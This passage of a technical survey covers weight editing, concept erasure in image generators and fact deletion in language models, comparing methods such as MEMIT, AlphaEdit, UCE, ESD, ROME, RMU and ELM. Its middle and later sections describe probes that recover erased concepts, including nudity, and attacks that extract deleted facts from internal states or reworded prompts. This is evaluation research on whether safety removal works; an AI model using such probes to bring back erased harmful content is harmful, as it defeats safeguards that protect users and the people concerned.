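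In Ren and colleagues' test, adding retrieval to an edited model worked better than editing alone but worse than retrieval with an unedited model. With retrieval, the original Llama 3.1 answered 46.4 per cent of the questions that required using a new fact. After AlphaEdit's edits, it answered 26.8 per cent with the same retrieval. After 100 ROME edits it answered none, because a collapsed model cannot use the text in its prompt either. So the edits had also weakened the model's ability to combine given information with what it had learned in training, even where AlphaEdit left the mathematics scores intact.

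### Edits in a batch and edits in sequence

Collapse might result from making edits one after another rather than from changing weights. Liu and colleagues tested this on CounterFact with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After about 2,000 sequential edits, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit lost most of their success on the edited facts, and the model became much worse at judging sentiment. When the researchers calculated all the edits in one batch, both scores held up at 10,000 edits.

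Their explanation is about the total size of the weight change. In a simple example, a model has a single weight and one old key of size 1 to protect. Each new fact also has a key of size 1, and the editor finds an error of 1 each time.

- An editor that ignores earlier edits, as MEMIT does in sequence, adds $1/(1+1) = 0.5$ at every step. After 1,000 edits the weight has moved by 500.
- An editor that also protects the keys of earlier edits, as AlphaEdit does, adds $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The total after 1,000 edits is about 6.5.
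- A batch calculation divides the sum of the errors by the sum of all the keys' squares, old and new. That gives $1000/1001$, or about 1.

In the general case, the upper limits on the weights' size follow the same pattern. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for the first kind of editor, grows with the logarithm of that number for the second, and stays constant for the batch. These are worst-case limits, and real errors partly cancel because they point in different directions. The limits therefore show which editors are safe from runaway growth, but not when the others will fail.

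This fits Ren and colleagues' theory better than it might seem. Their relative shift grows with every edit because they assume that successive edits push in the same direction by similar amounts. Edits need not follow that pattern if the editor accounts for all its earlier changes. Liu and colleagues' step for facts that arrive one at a time does this by reproducing the batch result after each edit, though rounding errors can accumulate over a long sequence and move the result away from the true batch solution.

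But a model can change a lot without collapsing, as Qwen3-8B did after 10,000 edits with this step. Batch editing prevents runaway weights, but 10,000 new facts still may not fit into a few matrices without displacing others.

### Normalisation over long sequences

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, approach long sequences from the editors that already survive them. They noticed that UltraEdit and RLEdit, which start from gradients, share a component that they name lifelong normalisation:

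1. For each new fact, the editor records the input to the chosen matrix and the gradient at its output, and joins them into one vector $z$.
2. It updates a running mean $m$ and a running standard deviation $s$ for each entry, taken over all the edits so far.
3. It replaces $z$ with $(z - m)/s$.
4. It calculates the weight change from these normalised vectors with a penalty on large changes. (RLEdit first passes them through its trained network.)

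For a batch of $n_t$ edits with average $\bar z_t$, which brings the total to $N_t$, the running mean becomes

$$m_t = m_{t-1} + \frac{n_t}{N_t}\,(\bar z_t - m_{t-1})$$

If 900 edits have averaged 0.2 for some entry and the next 100 average 0.7, the mean rises to 0.25. As the sequence gets longer, any one batch can change the editor's scale less.

Ma and colleagues ran both editors through 20,000 edits in 200 steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Performance collapsed when they removed the normalisation. They then applied only the second half of the sequence to a fresh model. Those edits did worse than they had on the model that had already absorbed 10,000 facts, although one would expect editing a fresh model to work better. The earlier edits had evidently improved the editor's estimate of a typical gradient. Ma and colleagues' own editor, StableEdit, therefore begins with a warm-up on similar facts.

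They also prove that successive weight changes become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size, so later edits interfere less with earlier ones. The proof assumes that all edits come from the same distribution and that the gradients' distribution changes more and more slowly. Thousands of questions from a single test set probably come close to meeting these assumptions, but years of corrections about whatever is in the news might not. A warm-up helps only if one can guess what the later edits will look like.

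These results contradict a general claim that weight editing must break down after enough edits. They don't contradict Ren and colleagues' measurements, which did not include UltraEdit, RLEdit or any batch-equivalent editor. However, some of the stability may come from edits that change little beyond the wording of an answer. In Gu and colleagues' tests, models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit chose the new answer from a list only slightly more often than an unedited model did.

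The two sides also define specificity differently. Ren and colleagues compare the edited model with the original, whereas Ma and colleagues compare it with the model one step earlier. Suppose each of 200 steps changed a random 1 per cent of the answers that should have stayed the same. Every step would score 99 per cent on Ma and colleagues' definition, but only about 13 per cent of the original answers would have stayed unchanged throughout.

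## Suppressed or removed: what tests of erased image models show

If an image generator no longer paints like Van Gogh, his style has been suppressed, meaning it doesn't appear in the pictures, but it may not have been removed from the weights. Plain prompts can't show whether it has, because "a village by Van Gogh" gives an ordinary village either way. A diffusion model draws something coherent even from a random string of letters, so the ordinary village could come from a model that no longer recognises the name, or from one that recognises it and steers the image away from his style.

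### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* describes two ways in which an eraser might work. Avoidance interferes with guidance, the push that a prompt gives to the picture. Destruction makes the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. Bayes' rule separates the two:

$$P(x \mid c) \propto P(x)\,P(c \mid x)$$

Here $P(x)$ is the probability that the model generates picture $x$ without a prompt, and $P(c \mid x)$ is the model's estimate of how well the picture fits prompt $c$. Classifier-free guidance has the same two parts, a prediction without a prompt and the difference the prompt makes. Avoidance changes $P(c \mid x)$, while destruction lowers $P(x)$.

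Suppose a model draws a church in 0.1 per cent of its pictures without a prompt, and the prompt "church" raises that rate 780-fold, to 78 per cent. Avoidance might reduce the prompt's effect to 40-fold, while destruction might leave its effect unchanged but lower the unprompted rate to 0.005 per cent. In both cases, the prompt then produces a church about 4 per cent of the time. But after avoidance, churches are as common as before in pictures made without the prompt, and another input that favours them may work as well as it did before.

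Destruction in this sense concerns how often a concept appears in the images, not what the weights hold, so it is different from removal. A model could in principle keep everything it needs to draw a church and almost never draw one. The conference version of the study (NeurIPS 2025) says only that destruction *potentially* removes the concept entirely.

The two mechanisms should differ in what the model draws instead. If guidance still works but the model can no longer draw Van Gogh's style, it should consistently draw the nearest thing it can. If guidance no longer steers toward anything in particular, the substitutes should vary. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* tested this by applying each edit at increasing strengths. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures moved steadily away from the original concept and settled on one substitute. With ESD, they moved away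 from it at low strengths, changed little after that, and were as varied as pictures drawn without a prompt. This test is only a rough guide to the mechanism, because an eraser that redirects "Van Gogh" to a fixed anchor concept also gives consistent substitutes, even though the model may still be able to draw his style.

### Seven erasers under the same probes

The study erased ten objects, such as a church and a French horn, and three styles, those of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol, from Stable Diffusion 1.4. It used seven erasers and then tried several kinds of probe:

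- **Optimised input.** A search looks for a prompt, or for a vector to use in place of a word, that makes the edited model draw the concept.
- **Visual context.** The edited model fills in the masked centre of a picture of the concept.
- **Half-finished pictures.** The unedited model does the first tenth or fifth of the denoising, and the edited model does the rest.
- **Added noise.** The prompt stays plain, but extra noise during generation lets the picture stray from its usual course.

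The table shows how often a classifier recognised the object, in per cent. The last column is for objects that the edit should have left alone. The table omits styles because the study judged them by a similarity score.

| | Plain prompt | Optimised vector | Optimised prompt | Finished from a tenth | Finished from a fifth | Added noise | Unrelated objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **UCE** | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
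| **ESD-x** | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| **RECE** | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| **ESD-u** | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| **Task vector** | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| **STEREO** | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| **Gradient ascent** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

The seven erasure methods give similar results on plain prompts. With an optimised vector, a model edited with UCE produced the erased object 71.2 per cent of the time, compared with 6.3 per cent for one edited with STEREO. The reported standard deviations are at most 3.6 points, so chance can't explain the gap. But STEREO and gradient ascent also did the most harm to unrelated objects. Only about 52 per cent of these were still recognisable, compared with 75.0 per cent after UCE.

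These two erasers probably resist the probes partly because they damaged the whole model, since a model that draws everything worse will also draw a recovered church worse. But this damage can't be the main reason. After gradient ascent, the model still drew other objects about half the time, while the most successful probe in the table recovered the target in only 6.5 per cent of cases.

The ranking also depends on the probe. STEREO resisted optimised inputs well, but the erased object came back in 21.2 per cent of pictures that the unedited model had begun and the STEREO model finished. With RECE, the object came back in only 7.2 per cent of pictures under an optimised prompt, but in 58.2 per cent under an optimised vector. In some cases, added noise brought back a church where both kinds of optimised input had failed.

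The visual-context figures are much less informative. After every edit, the classifier recognised the object in 62 to 69 per cent of the filled-in pictures, compared with 77.7 per cent for the unedited model. The mask covered only about a fifth of each picture, and the classifier was shown the whole picture, so it could often recognise a garbage truck from the unmasked parts. A similarity score for the masked area alone separates the erasers better. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 after UCE and 22.7 after STEREO. The task-vector model, which had resisted the optimised vector, still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*.

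The noise figures, by contrast, are higher than a single attempt would give, because for each prompt the study generated 24 noisy pictures and kept the one most similar to the target. Part of the effect also comes from the sampler. The plain-prompt rates are close to zero with a sampler that adds no randomness after the start. With a common sampler that adds a moderate amount at each step, the rate for UCE was already 16.9 per cent, and the probe's extra noise raised it only to 21.9 per cent. For ESD-u, the extra noise raised the rate from 13.0 to 27.7 per cent. How well an eraser works can therefore depend on a routine choice of sampler.

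These figures come from the preprint. Published notes on the conference version of *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* give the same values for the optimised inputs, the pictures finished from a tenth, the added noise and the unrelated objects. They also add a probe in which a small classifier, trained to recognise the concept in unfinished pictures, steers generation toward it. This recovered the object in 45.6 per cent of cases for UCE, 30.2 for the task vector, 5.8 for STEREO and 3.7 for gradient ascent. Adding noise raised this to 75.6 per cent for UCE and 20.3 for STEREO, but only 4.1 for gradient ascent.

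*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* concludes that most existing erasers steer the model away from a concept without destroying it. For UCE, this almost follows from the design, because UCE edits only the cross-attention matrices and leaves intact whatever the other weights contribute to drawing a church.

### Counting leaks and measuring the barrier

Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, asks how likely an edited model is to produce the concept in ordinary use. If $P$ is that probability, Zhu's measure is the barrier $B = -\log P$, so a rarer concept has a higher barrier. Counting pictures is a slow way to estimate a very small probability, but a result from control theory gives another route:

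$$B = -\log P(\text{concept appears}) = \min_u\ \mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\int \|u_t\|^2\,dt\right]$$

Here $u_t$ is a push on the image during denoising, and the minimum is over all pushes that ensure the concept appears. If the model often generates the concept anyway, a slight push is enough. For example, samples above 3 from a standard normal distribution are rarer than samples above 2, and half the squared push is larger for pushing a sample up by 3 ($3^2/2 = 4.5$) than by 2 ($2^2/2 = 2$).

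The test searches for the smallest push that makes the concept appear while the model's weights and prompt stay fixed. Two unrelated image recognisers must both detect the concept, because a search against only one might find an image in which it detects the concept by mistake.

To compare the barrier with what the models actually produce, Zhu generated 1,500 images from each model and used other detectors to count those showing the erased concept. The results for nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are below. The indirect prompts are the 931 sexual prompts from the usual benchmark, most of which don't mention nudity.

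| | Barrier | Leakage, explicit prompts (%) | Leakage, indirect prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Unedited** | about 0 | 88.2 | – |
| **Safe Latent Diffusion** | near 0 | 85.5 | 14.1 |
| **UCE** | 3.9 | 16.4 | at least 8.0 |
| **ESD** | 75.5 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| **RECE** | 224.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Safe Latent Diffusion, which doesn't change the model's weights, did almost nothing against explicit prompts. An evaluation that used only indirect prompts would have missed this. Zhu contrasts Safe Latent Diffusion's sixfold change between the two sets of prompts with the stability of the methods that edit weights. The contrast holds for RECE but not really for ESD, whose rate rose fivefold, from 1.9 to 9.8 per cent.

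The ranking of the erasers is more reliable than the rates. Two other nudity detectors, of different types, ranked the weight edits in the same order on the same pictures. But the detectors flagged very different numbers of pictures, and their agreement on individual pictures was poor (at most 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

The barrier is also a ranking, not a probability. If it were one, ESD's barrier of 75.5 would mean that it leaks about once in $10^{33}$ pictures, but it actually leaked once in ten. Zhu says that the absolute values are not calibrated and fall as the search continues. A longer search cut the barrier for UCE on gas pumps from 286 to 152.

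In all 18 comparisons where two erasers of the same concept differed, the one with the higher barrier leaked less. However, eleven of these include Safe Latent Diffusion, which has almost no barrier and leaks heavily. The other seven compare weight edits with one another, and they are good evidence that the barrier can rank erasers, but the sample is small.

Zhu also used the smallest pushes to locate what was left of a concept. Using a closed-form edit to remove the directions these pushes revealed cut UCE's nudity leakage from 16.2 per cent to none in 1,500 pictures, which implies a true rate below roughly 0.2 per cent. Removing the same number of random directions did not eliminate the leakage. The pushes therefore located something specific in the edited model, but a model that leaks nothing under these prompts may still be suppressing the concept.

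Zhu's UCE edit left churches in 85.9 per cent of pictures, which is hard to fit with the other studies. In the seven-eraser study, UCE's plain-prompt average was 4.4 per cent over ten objects, one of which was also a church. A church rate of 85.9 per cent would by itself have brought that average to 8.6, so the two studies differed in the edit, the detector, or both. For sexual content, *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2025) found that UCE left it in 60.4 per cent of pictures, close to the unedited model's 64.7, while ESD and Safe Latent Diffusion both cut it to about 34. A UCE result seems to apply to one particular set of targets, anchors and preserved words, and may not carry over to another.

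### Putting features back

In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders, which SAeUron also uses, on the unedited model's activations. They identified which cat features erasure had weakened by comparing matched prompts, such as the same scene with a cat and with a dog, before and after erasure. During generation, they added the unedited model's values for a few dozen of these features to the edited model's activations, leaving the prompt and weights unchanged. They tested the result on scenes they had not used to choose the features.

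A control experiment moved the same values onto other, randomly chosen features. The table shows how often, in per cent, a detector found the concept after the real features were put back. With the random features, the detection rate never exceeded 8 per cent in these columns.

| | Unedited | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | MACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cat** | 100 | 76 | 74 | 10 | 62 |
| **Bicycle** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
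| **Truck** | 100 | 62 | 96 | 79 | 34 |
| **Fire hydrant** | 100 | 92 | 69 | 18 | 56 |
| **Van Gogh** | 68 | 15 | 12 | 0 | – |
| **Monet** | 47 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Seurat** | 84 | 78 | 94 | 55 | 91 |
| **Kirchner** | 89 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| **Pikachu** | 100 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| **Stormtrooper** | 100 | 35 | 78 | 50 | 31 |
| **Spider-Man** | 100 | 55 | 24 | 4 | 3 |
| **Nudity** | 91 | 59 | 71 | 48 | 77 |

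Objects and nudity came back often. Van Gogh, Monet and the expressionist Ernst Ludwig Kirchner seldom did, and the fictional characters varied.

These results don't show that erasers remove styles and only suppress objects. The audit adds one fixed direction everywhere in the picture, which may suit a cat better than a way of painting, and Shi and colleagues say that a failure to restore a concept applies only to the direction and strength they tried. Their detector also recognised Monet's style in fewer than half of the unedited model's pictures. Seurat's style, which uses small dots, came back more often than almost any object. It appeared more often after ESD-x with the features restored (94 per cent) than in the unedited model (84 per cent), perhaps because the added direction produces a dotted texture more or less by itself.

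The successes should also be discounted somewhat. Shi and colleagues call these results exploratory, and for each pair of concept and eraser, their table reports the better result from two ways of choosing where to add the features. Some recovered pictures showed only the target's texture or parts of it, rather than, for example, a whole cat in the requested scene.

### The disagreement about ESD

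The studies reach different conclusions about ESD. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* classes both versions of ESD, along with UCE, as avoidance. Zhu reports a much higher mean barrier for ESD than for UCE (257.6 against 145.9) over a larger set of erased models, and concludes that ESD's training removes the concept from the network's predictions.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating ESD as one method. ESD-x and UCE both change only cross-attention, and they behave alike under most probes. An optimised vector recovered 65.9 per cent of objects with ESD-x and 71.2 per cent with UCE, and the restored features brought back the four objects in the table at average rates of 85 and 83 per cent respectively. For ESD-u, which changes the other layers, the optimised vector recovered 31.8 per cent and the restored features 52 per cent. Zhu gives a single figure for ESD, so it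 is unclear how far the result applies to each version.

The rest may arise because Zhu calculates the barrier with the concept's name in the prompt. After ESD, that name pushes the picture away from the concept. Any push toward the concept must first overcome this repulsion, and the barrier grows with the square of the push needed. If a push of 1 would be enough in a model that merely ignored the word, the barrier is 0.5. If the name also pushes back by 1, the push has to be 2 and the barrier is 2, four times as high. ESD could therefore have a high barrier with $P(x)$ hardly changed, which is avoidance in the sense defined above. UCE maps the word to something neutral, so there is less repulsion to overcome.

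If this is right, the barrier predicts leakage well because leakage also happens with the concept's name in the prompt, but it is a much weaker measure of removal. Recalculating the barrier with an empty prompt would test this explanation. ESD's advantage over UCE should shrink if ESD mostly repels the concept, and persist if the model has become unlikely to generate it.

An erased concept that rarely appears by itself can still be easy to bring back, as tests on nudity show. Zhu found that ESD leaked less nudity than UCE. Yet Shi and colleagues restored it more often after ESD-x (71 per cent) than after UCE (59 per cent), though less often after ESD-u (48 per cent).

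### From recovery to presence

Many papers infer from a successful recovery that the concept never left the model, among them Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*. Spelled out, the argument is:

1. With a certain probe, the edited model draws a church.
2. The probe did not itself contain what a church looks like.
3. So the weights still hold it.

Everything depends on the second step, and the probes differ greatly in how well they satisfy it.

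Random noise contains no information about churches, so when extra noise makes an erased model produce one from a plain prompt, the shape must have come from the model. The 20 to 30 per cent rates for UCE and both versions of ESD are therefore stronger evidence that the model kept the concept than the much higher rates under optimised vectors, even after allowing for the choice of the best of 24 pictures. The preprint also sketches a proof that noise can recover a concept, but the proof adds little because it assumes that traces of the concept remain. Gaussian noise also makes almost any picture possible, so the probability of producing a church would be above zero even for a model that had never seen one.

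An optimised vector can hold a lot of information. Researchers originally developed the technique, textual inversion, to make a generator draw things its vocabulary didn't cover, such as a user's own toy, from a few photographs. Even if the concept of a church had been removed from a model, an optimised vector might still produce one by combining towers, pointed windows and stone, which the model still draws well. The UCE result of 71.2 per cent is therefore compatible with either suppression or removal.

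Half-finished pictures come from the unedited model and may already contain the outline of a church. Shi and colleagues also took the features they put back from the unedited model, and they acknowledge that their result has several possible explanations. The edit may have weakened the model's response to the concept, the added direction may bypass a blocked pathway, or the edited model may build the concept from the information supplied.

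A starting point computed from a picture of the target can contain even more information about it, perhaps nearly the whole picture. In *M-ErasureBench* (2026), probes of this kind, used with full access to the model, recovered more than half of the pictures in nearly every category for almost every eraser. Because these probes succeed almost everywhere, their success is weak evidence about any particular edit. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) goes further and trains edited models on a few reference images of the concept, which directly supplies what was meant to be erased.

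Comparing erasure methods partly tests whether an optimised vector can produce the erased concept by itself. The seven-eraser study applied the same kinds of probe to every edited model, and an optimised vector succeeded 71.2 per cent of the time after UCE and 0.6 per cent after gradient ascent. If the vector were enough on its own, it should have succeeded in both models. But gradient ascent also made the model worse at drawing other objects, so the vector may have failed because that model was worse at following a detailed description. Running the same search for an object that neither model had seen would show how much of the gap comes from this damage.

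Random directions test whether any disturbance of the same size would bring the concept back. For most concepts it did not, so the direction that Shi and colleagues chose has a specific connection with cats or bicycles. This doesn't show whether the direction activates knowledge still in the model or supplies knowledge that had been removed. The control is most informative where random directions also restore the concept. After SDErasure, the chosen directions restored bicycles in 81 per cent of pictures and random ones in 44 per cent. Random directions contain no description of a bicycle, so that model almost certainly still contained one.

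The most direct control is a model that never trained on the concept. Let $R$ be the share of pictures in which a probe produces it. The evidence that an edited model has kept the concept is then

$$R(\text{edited model}) - R(\text{model never trained on it})$$

UCE's 71.2 per cent would be weak evidence that anything remained if an optimised vector also produced churches 65 per cent of the time in a model never trained on them, but very strong evidence if that figure were 2 per cent. The comparison also provides a testable definition of removal. As far as a given probe can show, an edit has removed a concept if the probe works no better on the edited model than on the model never trained on that concept.

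Training a second Stable Diffusion without churches would be very expensive, but smaller models would do for the control. One could train two small image generators on the same labelled pictures, except with one category left out for the second, then erase that category from the first and run the same probes on both. This would show how much of the category each probe itself supplies, though the result might differ for a larger model, which has more related material to build from. Styles would be harder to test than objects, because the comparison model would still learn some of Van Gogh's style from his imitators.

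Even this control can't prove removal, since an untried probe might still reveal a difference. The STEREO model produced no erased objects on plain prompts and few under optimised inputs, but in a fifth of cases it finished a picture of an erased object, which the first two tests alone would have missed.

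## Deleting a fact from a language model

Deletion removes a fact from a language model without replacing it. An edit supplies a new answer, while refusal training only teaches the model to decline. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues note in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that removal in the strict sense usually means retraining from scratch. A method that changes an existing model can only imitate the result of retraining, and its developer has to decide what the model should answer afterwards.

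### What the model should say afterwards

The model could say that it doesn't know, make a plausible guess, or answer as a model never shown the fact would.

"I don't know" seems the most honest reply after a fact is deleted, but models have to learn to say it. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small language models in three languages. The models had more difficulty predicting text about unfamiliar things, but expressed no more doubt about it. The Classical Chinese model expressed doubt more often on familiar topics than on unfamiliar ones (8.3 against 3.5 per cent), because its training texts use "this foolish minister does not know" as a courtesy. A denial can also be false if the model claims it was never trained on the deleted fact. According to *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026), the explanation such models give most often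 is a gap in their training, and one of the stock replies in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) is "That hasn't been included in my training data." A distinctive denial may also reveal that someone wanted the fact removed.

A model never shown the fact might do either of the other two things. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an idealised model that, when asked about a fact it has never seen, sometimes abstains and otherwise picks at random among the plausible answers. How well this works as a standard depends on the fact:

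- **A private phone number.** Other facts don't imply it, so a model never shown the number can only abstain or guess, and a guess at seven unknown digits is right once in ten million. Abstaining is better, since an invented number may belong to someone else.
- **A novel's plot.** A guess does little harm here, and "I don't know" would be an odd way to continue a story. But a model that never saw the novel may have seen reviews and an encyclopaedia article, so the developer has to decide whether to delete what those contain too.
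- **Angela Merkel's mother tongue.** A model never shown this fact would probably still infer "German" from her career in German politics. That answer is acceptable if the aim is to remove the influence of certain sentences. If the model must never give it, the developer also has to damage the related facts or the inference.

Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem for images. A generator trained without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man might still draw something that resembles him.

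### Empty answers and a budget of guesses

The simplest way to delete a fact is to edit the model so that its answer carries no information. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ROME and MEMIT to make a model answer "dummy", which worked better than making it answer "I don't know".

They count a fact as incompletely deleted if someone can find the answer within a set of $B$ guesses. An attacker may be able to check several guesses, as with passwords, or act on all of them at once, for instance by writing to every candidate email address. And a person who asked for the deletion of their phone number would hardly be satisfied if it still appeared among ten candidates. For $N$ facts with answers $y_i$ and sets of guesses $C_i$, the measure is

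$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[y_i \in C_i], \qquad |C_i| = B$$

Patil and colleagues used ROME to delete 587 CounterFact facts from GPT-J, one at a time. The edits worked by the usual measures, and accuracy on other, randomly chosen facts changed by less than one percentage point. But with 20 guesses per fact, they recovered 38 per cent of the deleted answers from the model's internal states and 29 per cent from its replies to reworded prompts. Traces of the deleted answers remained in the intermediate layers, where the old answer often ranked among the most probable words before disappearing at the final layer.

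They also tried other goals for the edit. The table shows the percentage of answers recovered with 20 guesses and the loss of accuracy on neighbouring facts, in percentage points. The figure for internal states is from the more successful of two attacks.

| Goal of the edit | From internal states | From rewordings | Loss on neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give an empty answer** | 37.7 | 29.0 | 3.8 |
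| **Make the old answer improbable** | 25.4 | 22.8 | 8.7 |
| **Give a false answer** | 99.8 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| **Make intermediate layers undecided** | 2.4 | 27.9 | 6.3 |
| **Cover rewordings as well** | 60.7 | 29.3 | 6.2 |

The ordinary fact edit in the third row left the true answer among the 20 candidates almost every time, but on ZsRE it did so only 45.1 per cent of the time, so the result depends on the facts. Editing for the fourth goal nearly eliminated the traces in the internal states but hardly helped against rewordings. Including rewordings in the edit didn't help against new ones, unless the edit was so strong that accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 27.8 points. MEMIT did worse than ROME in most of these tests. With the empty answer on ZsRE, attackers recovered up to 89 per cent of the answers.

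The measure doesn't subtract the score that a model would get if it had never been trained on the fact. Twenty guesses cover most plausible mother tongues but almost no phone numbers, so some of the 38 per cent could be luck. Luck is less likely to explain the 18 per cent that the researchers recovered with a single guess. GPT-J dates from 2021, and these percentages may not hold for newer models or editing methods.

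### Generic replacements for a novel

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter novels. They rejected the obvious method of penalising the model whenever it correctly predicts the next word of the books. After "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is", penalising the next word, "Harry", would mostly damage the model's ability to use the phrase "my name is". Penalising "Ron" as the name of Harry's best friend would make the model answer "Hermione" instead.

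They instead trained the model toward the word that a model without the books would have predicted, which they call the generic prediction. They estimated it as follows:

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books, so that it favours Harry Potter words even more.
2. Have GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books, with ordinary counterparts. "Quidditch" becomes "Skyball", and "Hogwarts" becomes "Mystic Academy". The final list had about 1,500 entries.
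3. Run the original model on the text with these substitutions and record its score for each possible next word.
4. Lower the scores of words that the further-trained copy favours more.
5. Train the model to predict the resulting words when it reads the original text.

The fourth step uses the formula

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v - \alpha\,\max(v_{\text{copy}} - v,\ 0)$$

where $v$ holds the recorded scores and $\alpha$ was 5. If "Ron" scores 10 and "Tom" 6, and the copy gives them 11 and 6, the score for "Ron" falls to 5 and "Tom" becomes the target.

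The final training took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. A score for familiarity with the Harry Potter books fell from 0.290 to 0.007, while results on common benchmarks fell by at most about 2.6 points. The altered model completed "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with "a talking cat and a dragon". But it still listed Hogwarts among famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich released the model so that others could look for more leaks.

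*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model trained to forget the Harry Potter books still readily gave facts about Harry Potter when asked in Russian. The model also lost facts it should have kept. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), it answered that Rowling did not write the series and that no series of that name existed. A model trained without the novels would probably have learned both facts from newspapers. Such a model is a fairer reference for judging how well unlearning worked, and *Harry Potter is Still Here!* (2025) uses one, ICLM-7B.

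Even when a language model convincingly appears not to know a fact, that is weak evidence that the fact has been deleted. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), instructions alone made an unaltered Llama 2 answer that it had never heard of Hagrid.

The method also suits fiction better than most other material. Eldan and Russinovich expect it to work less well on non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names to replace and contains ideas that a list of substitutions can't cover.

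### Scrambled representations

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wanted to remove knowledge that could help someone build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Here it matters little what the model says instead, as long as it is of no use. Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), therefore sets no target answer and disrupts the model's internal states:

$$L = \|h_\theta(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \beta\,\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta^*}(x_r)\|^2$$

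Here $h_\theta(x)$ is the state at one chosen layer for text $x$, and $\theta^*$ is the original weights. The first term pushes the state for text to forget, $x_f$, toward a fixed random direction $u$ with strength $c$. The second term, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the state for other text, $x_r$, close to its original value. HiRM applies much the same method to the text encoder of an image generator.

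*Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) tested RMU on Zephyr-7B with multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent. Accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 64.4 to 30.5 per cent, while accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 58.5 to 57.5. But the model became much less fluent when writing about the forgotten topic, whereas a model that had never been shown the topic would still write fluently. In Llama 3 8B, RMU left accuracy on hazardous biology at 49.4 per cent and cut accuracy on general knowledge from 62.1 to 40.1, although other settings might have worked better.

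The direction does not have to be random. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced it with one associated with truthfulness, and the models became more truthful on a standard test while still forgetting the hazardous material. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for disturbing all features alike, although harmless and harmful knowledge overlap.

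### Guidance from expert to novice

Gandikota and colleagues give the model a definite target instead. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), adapts the guidance idea behind the image eraser ESD. It asks how the next-word probabilities would change if the text came from an expert on the topic or from a novice, and shifts the model from the first toward the second:

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P(w)\left(\frac{P(w \mid \text{novice})}{P(w \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

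Here $w$ is a possible next word, and each condition is a short introduction placed before the text. In log form, the formula adds $\eta$ times the difference between the two predictions, much as ESD subtracts the effect of "Van Gogh". Suppose "Ron" and "Tom" each have a probability of 0.5. The expert introduction changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice introduction changes them to 0.2 and 0.8. With $\eta = 1$, the formula gives 0.125 and 2, or about 0.06 and 0.94 after scaling them to sum to one.

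ELM trains small additions to the early layers so that the model gives these probabilities for text on the topic and keeps its original probabilities for other text. Smaller models also need training on passages generated with the formula, or they produce gibberish about the topic.

Gandikota and colleagues compared the methods on multiple-choice questions about Harry Potter in Llama 2 7B. All figures are percentages.

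| | Harry Potter | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 66.4 | 47.0 |
| **Generic replacements** | 58.6 | 43.1 |
| **RMU** | 51.0 | 44.2 |
| **ELM** | 38.3 | 45.3 |

Generic replacements therefore changed what the model wrote far more than what it could recognise. ELM did best, though the model still scored well above chance. ELM also worked on larger models, cutting accuracy on hazardous biology from 82.7 to 32.7 per cent in Qwen2.5-32B and from 82.4 to 32.1 per cent in Llama 3 70B. Qwen's general knowledge score fell only from 80.8 to 78.8. In Zephyr-7B, simple classifiers that read the model's internal states did little better than chance.

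The developers ran these tests themselves, and ELM's text about erased topics sometimes makes little sense. Chance-level accuracy may also be the wrong target, because a model never shown the hazardous texts would still know ordinary biology and could probably rule out some wrong options. In place of such a model, ELM uses the original model's imitation of a novice, which may know more or less than such a model would.

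### An attribute that linear classifiers cannot use

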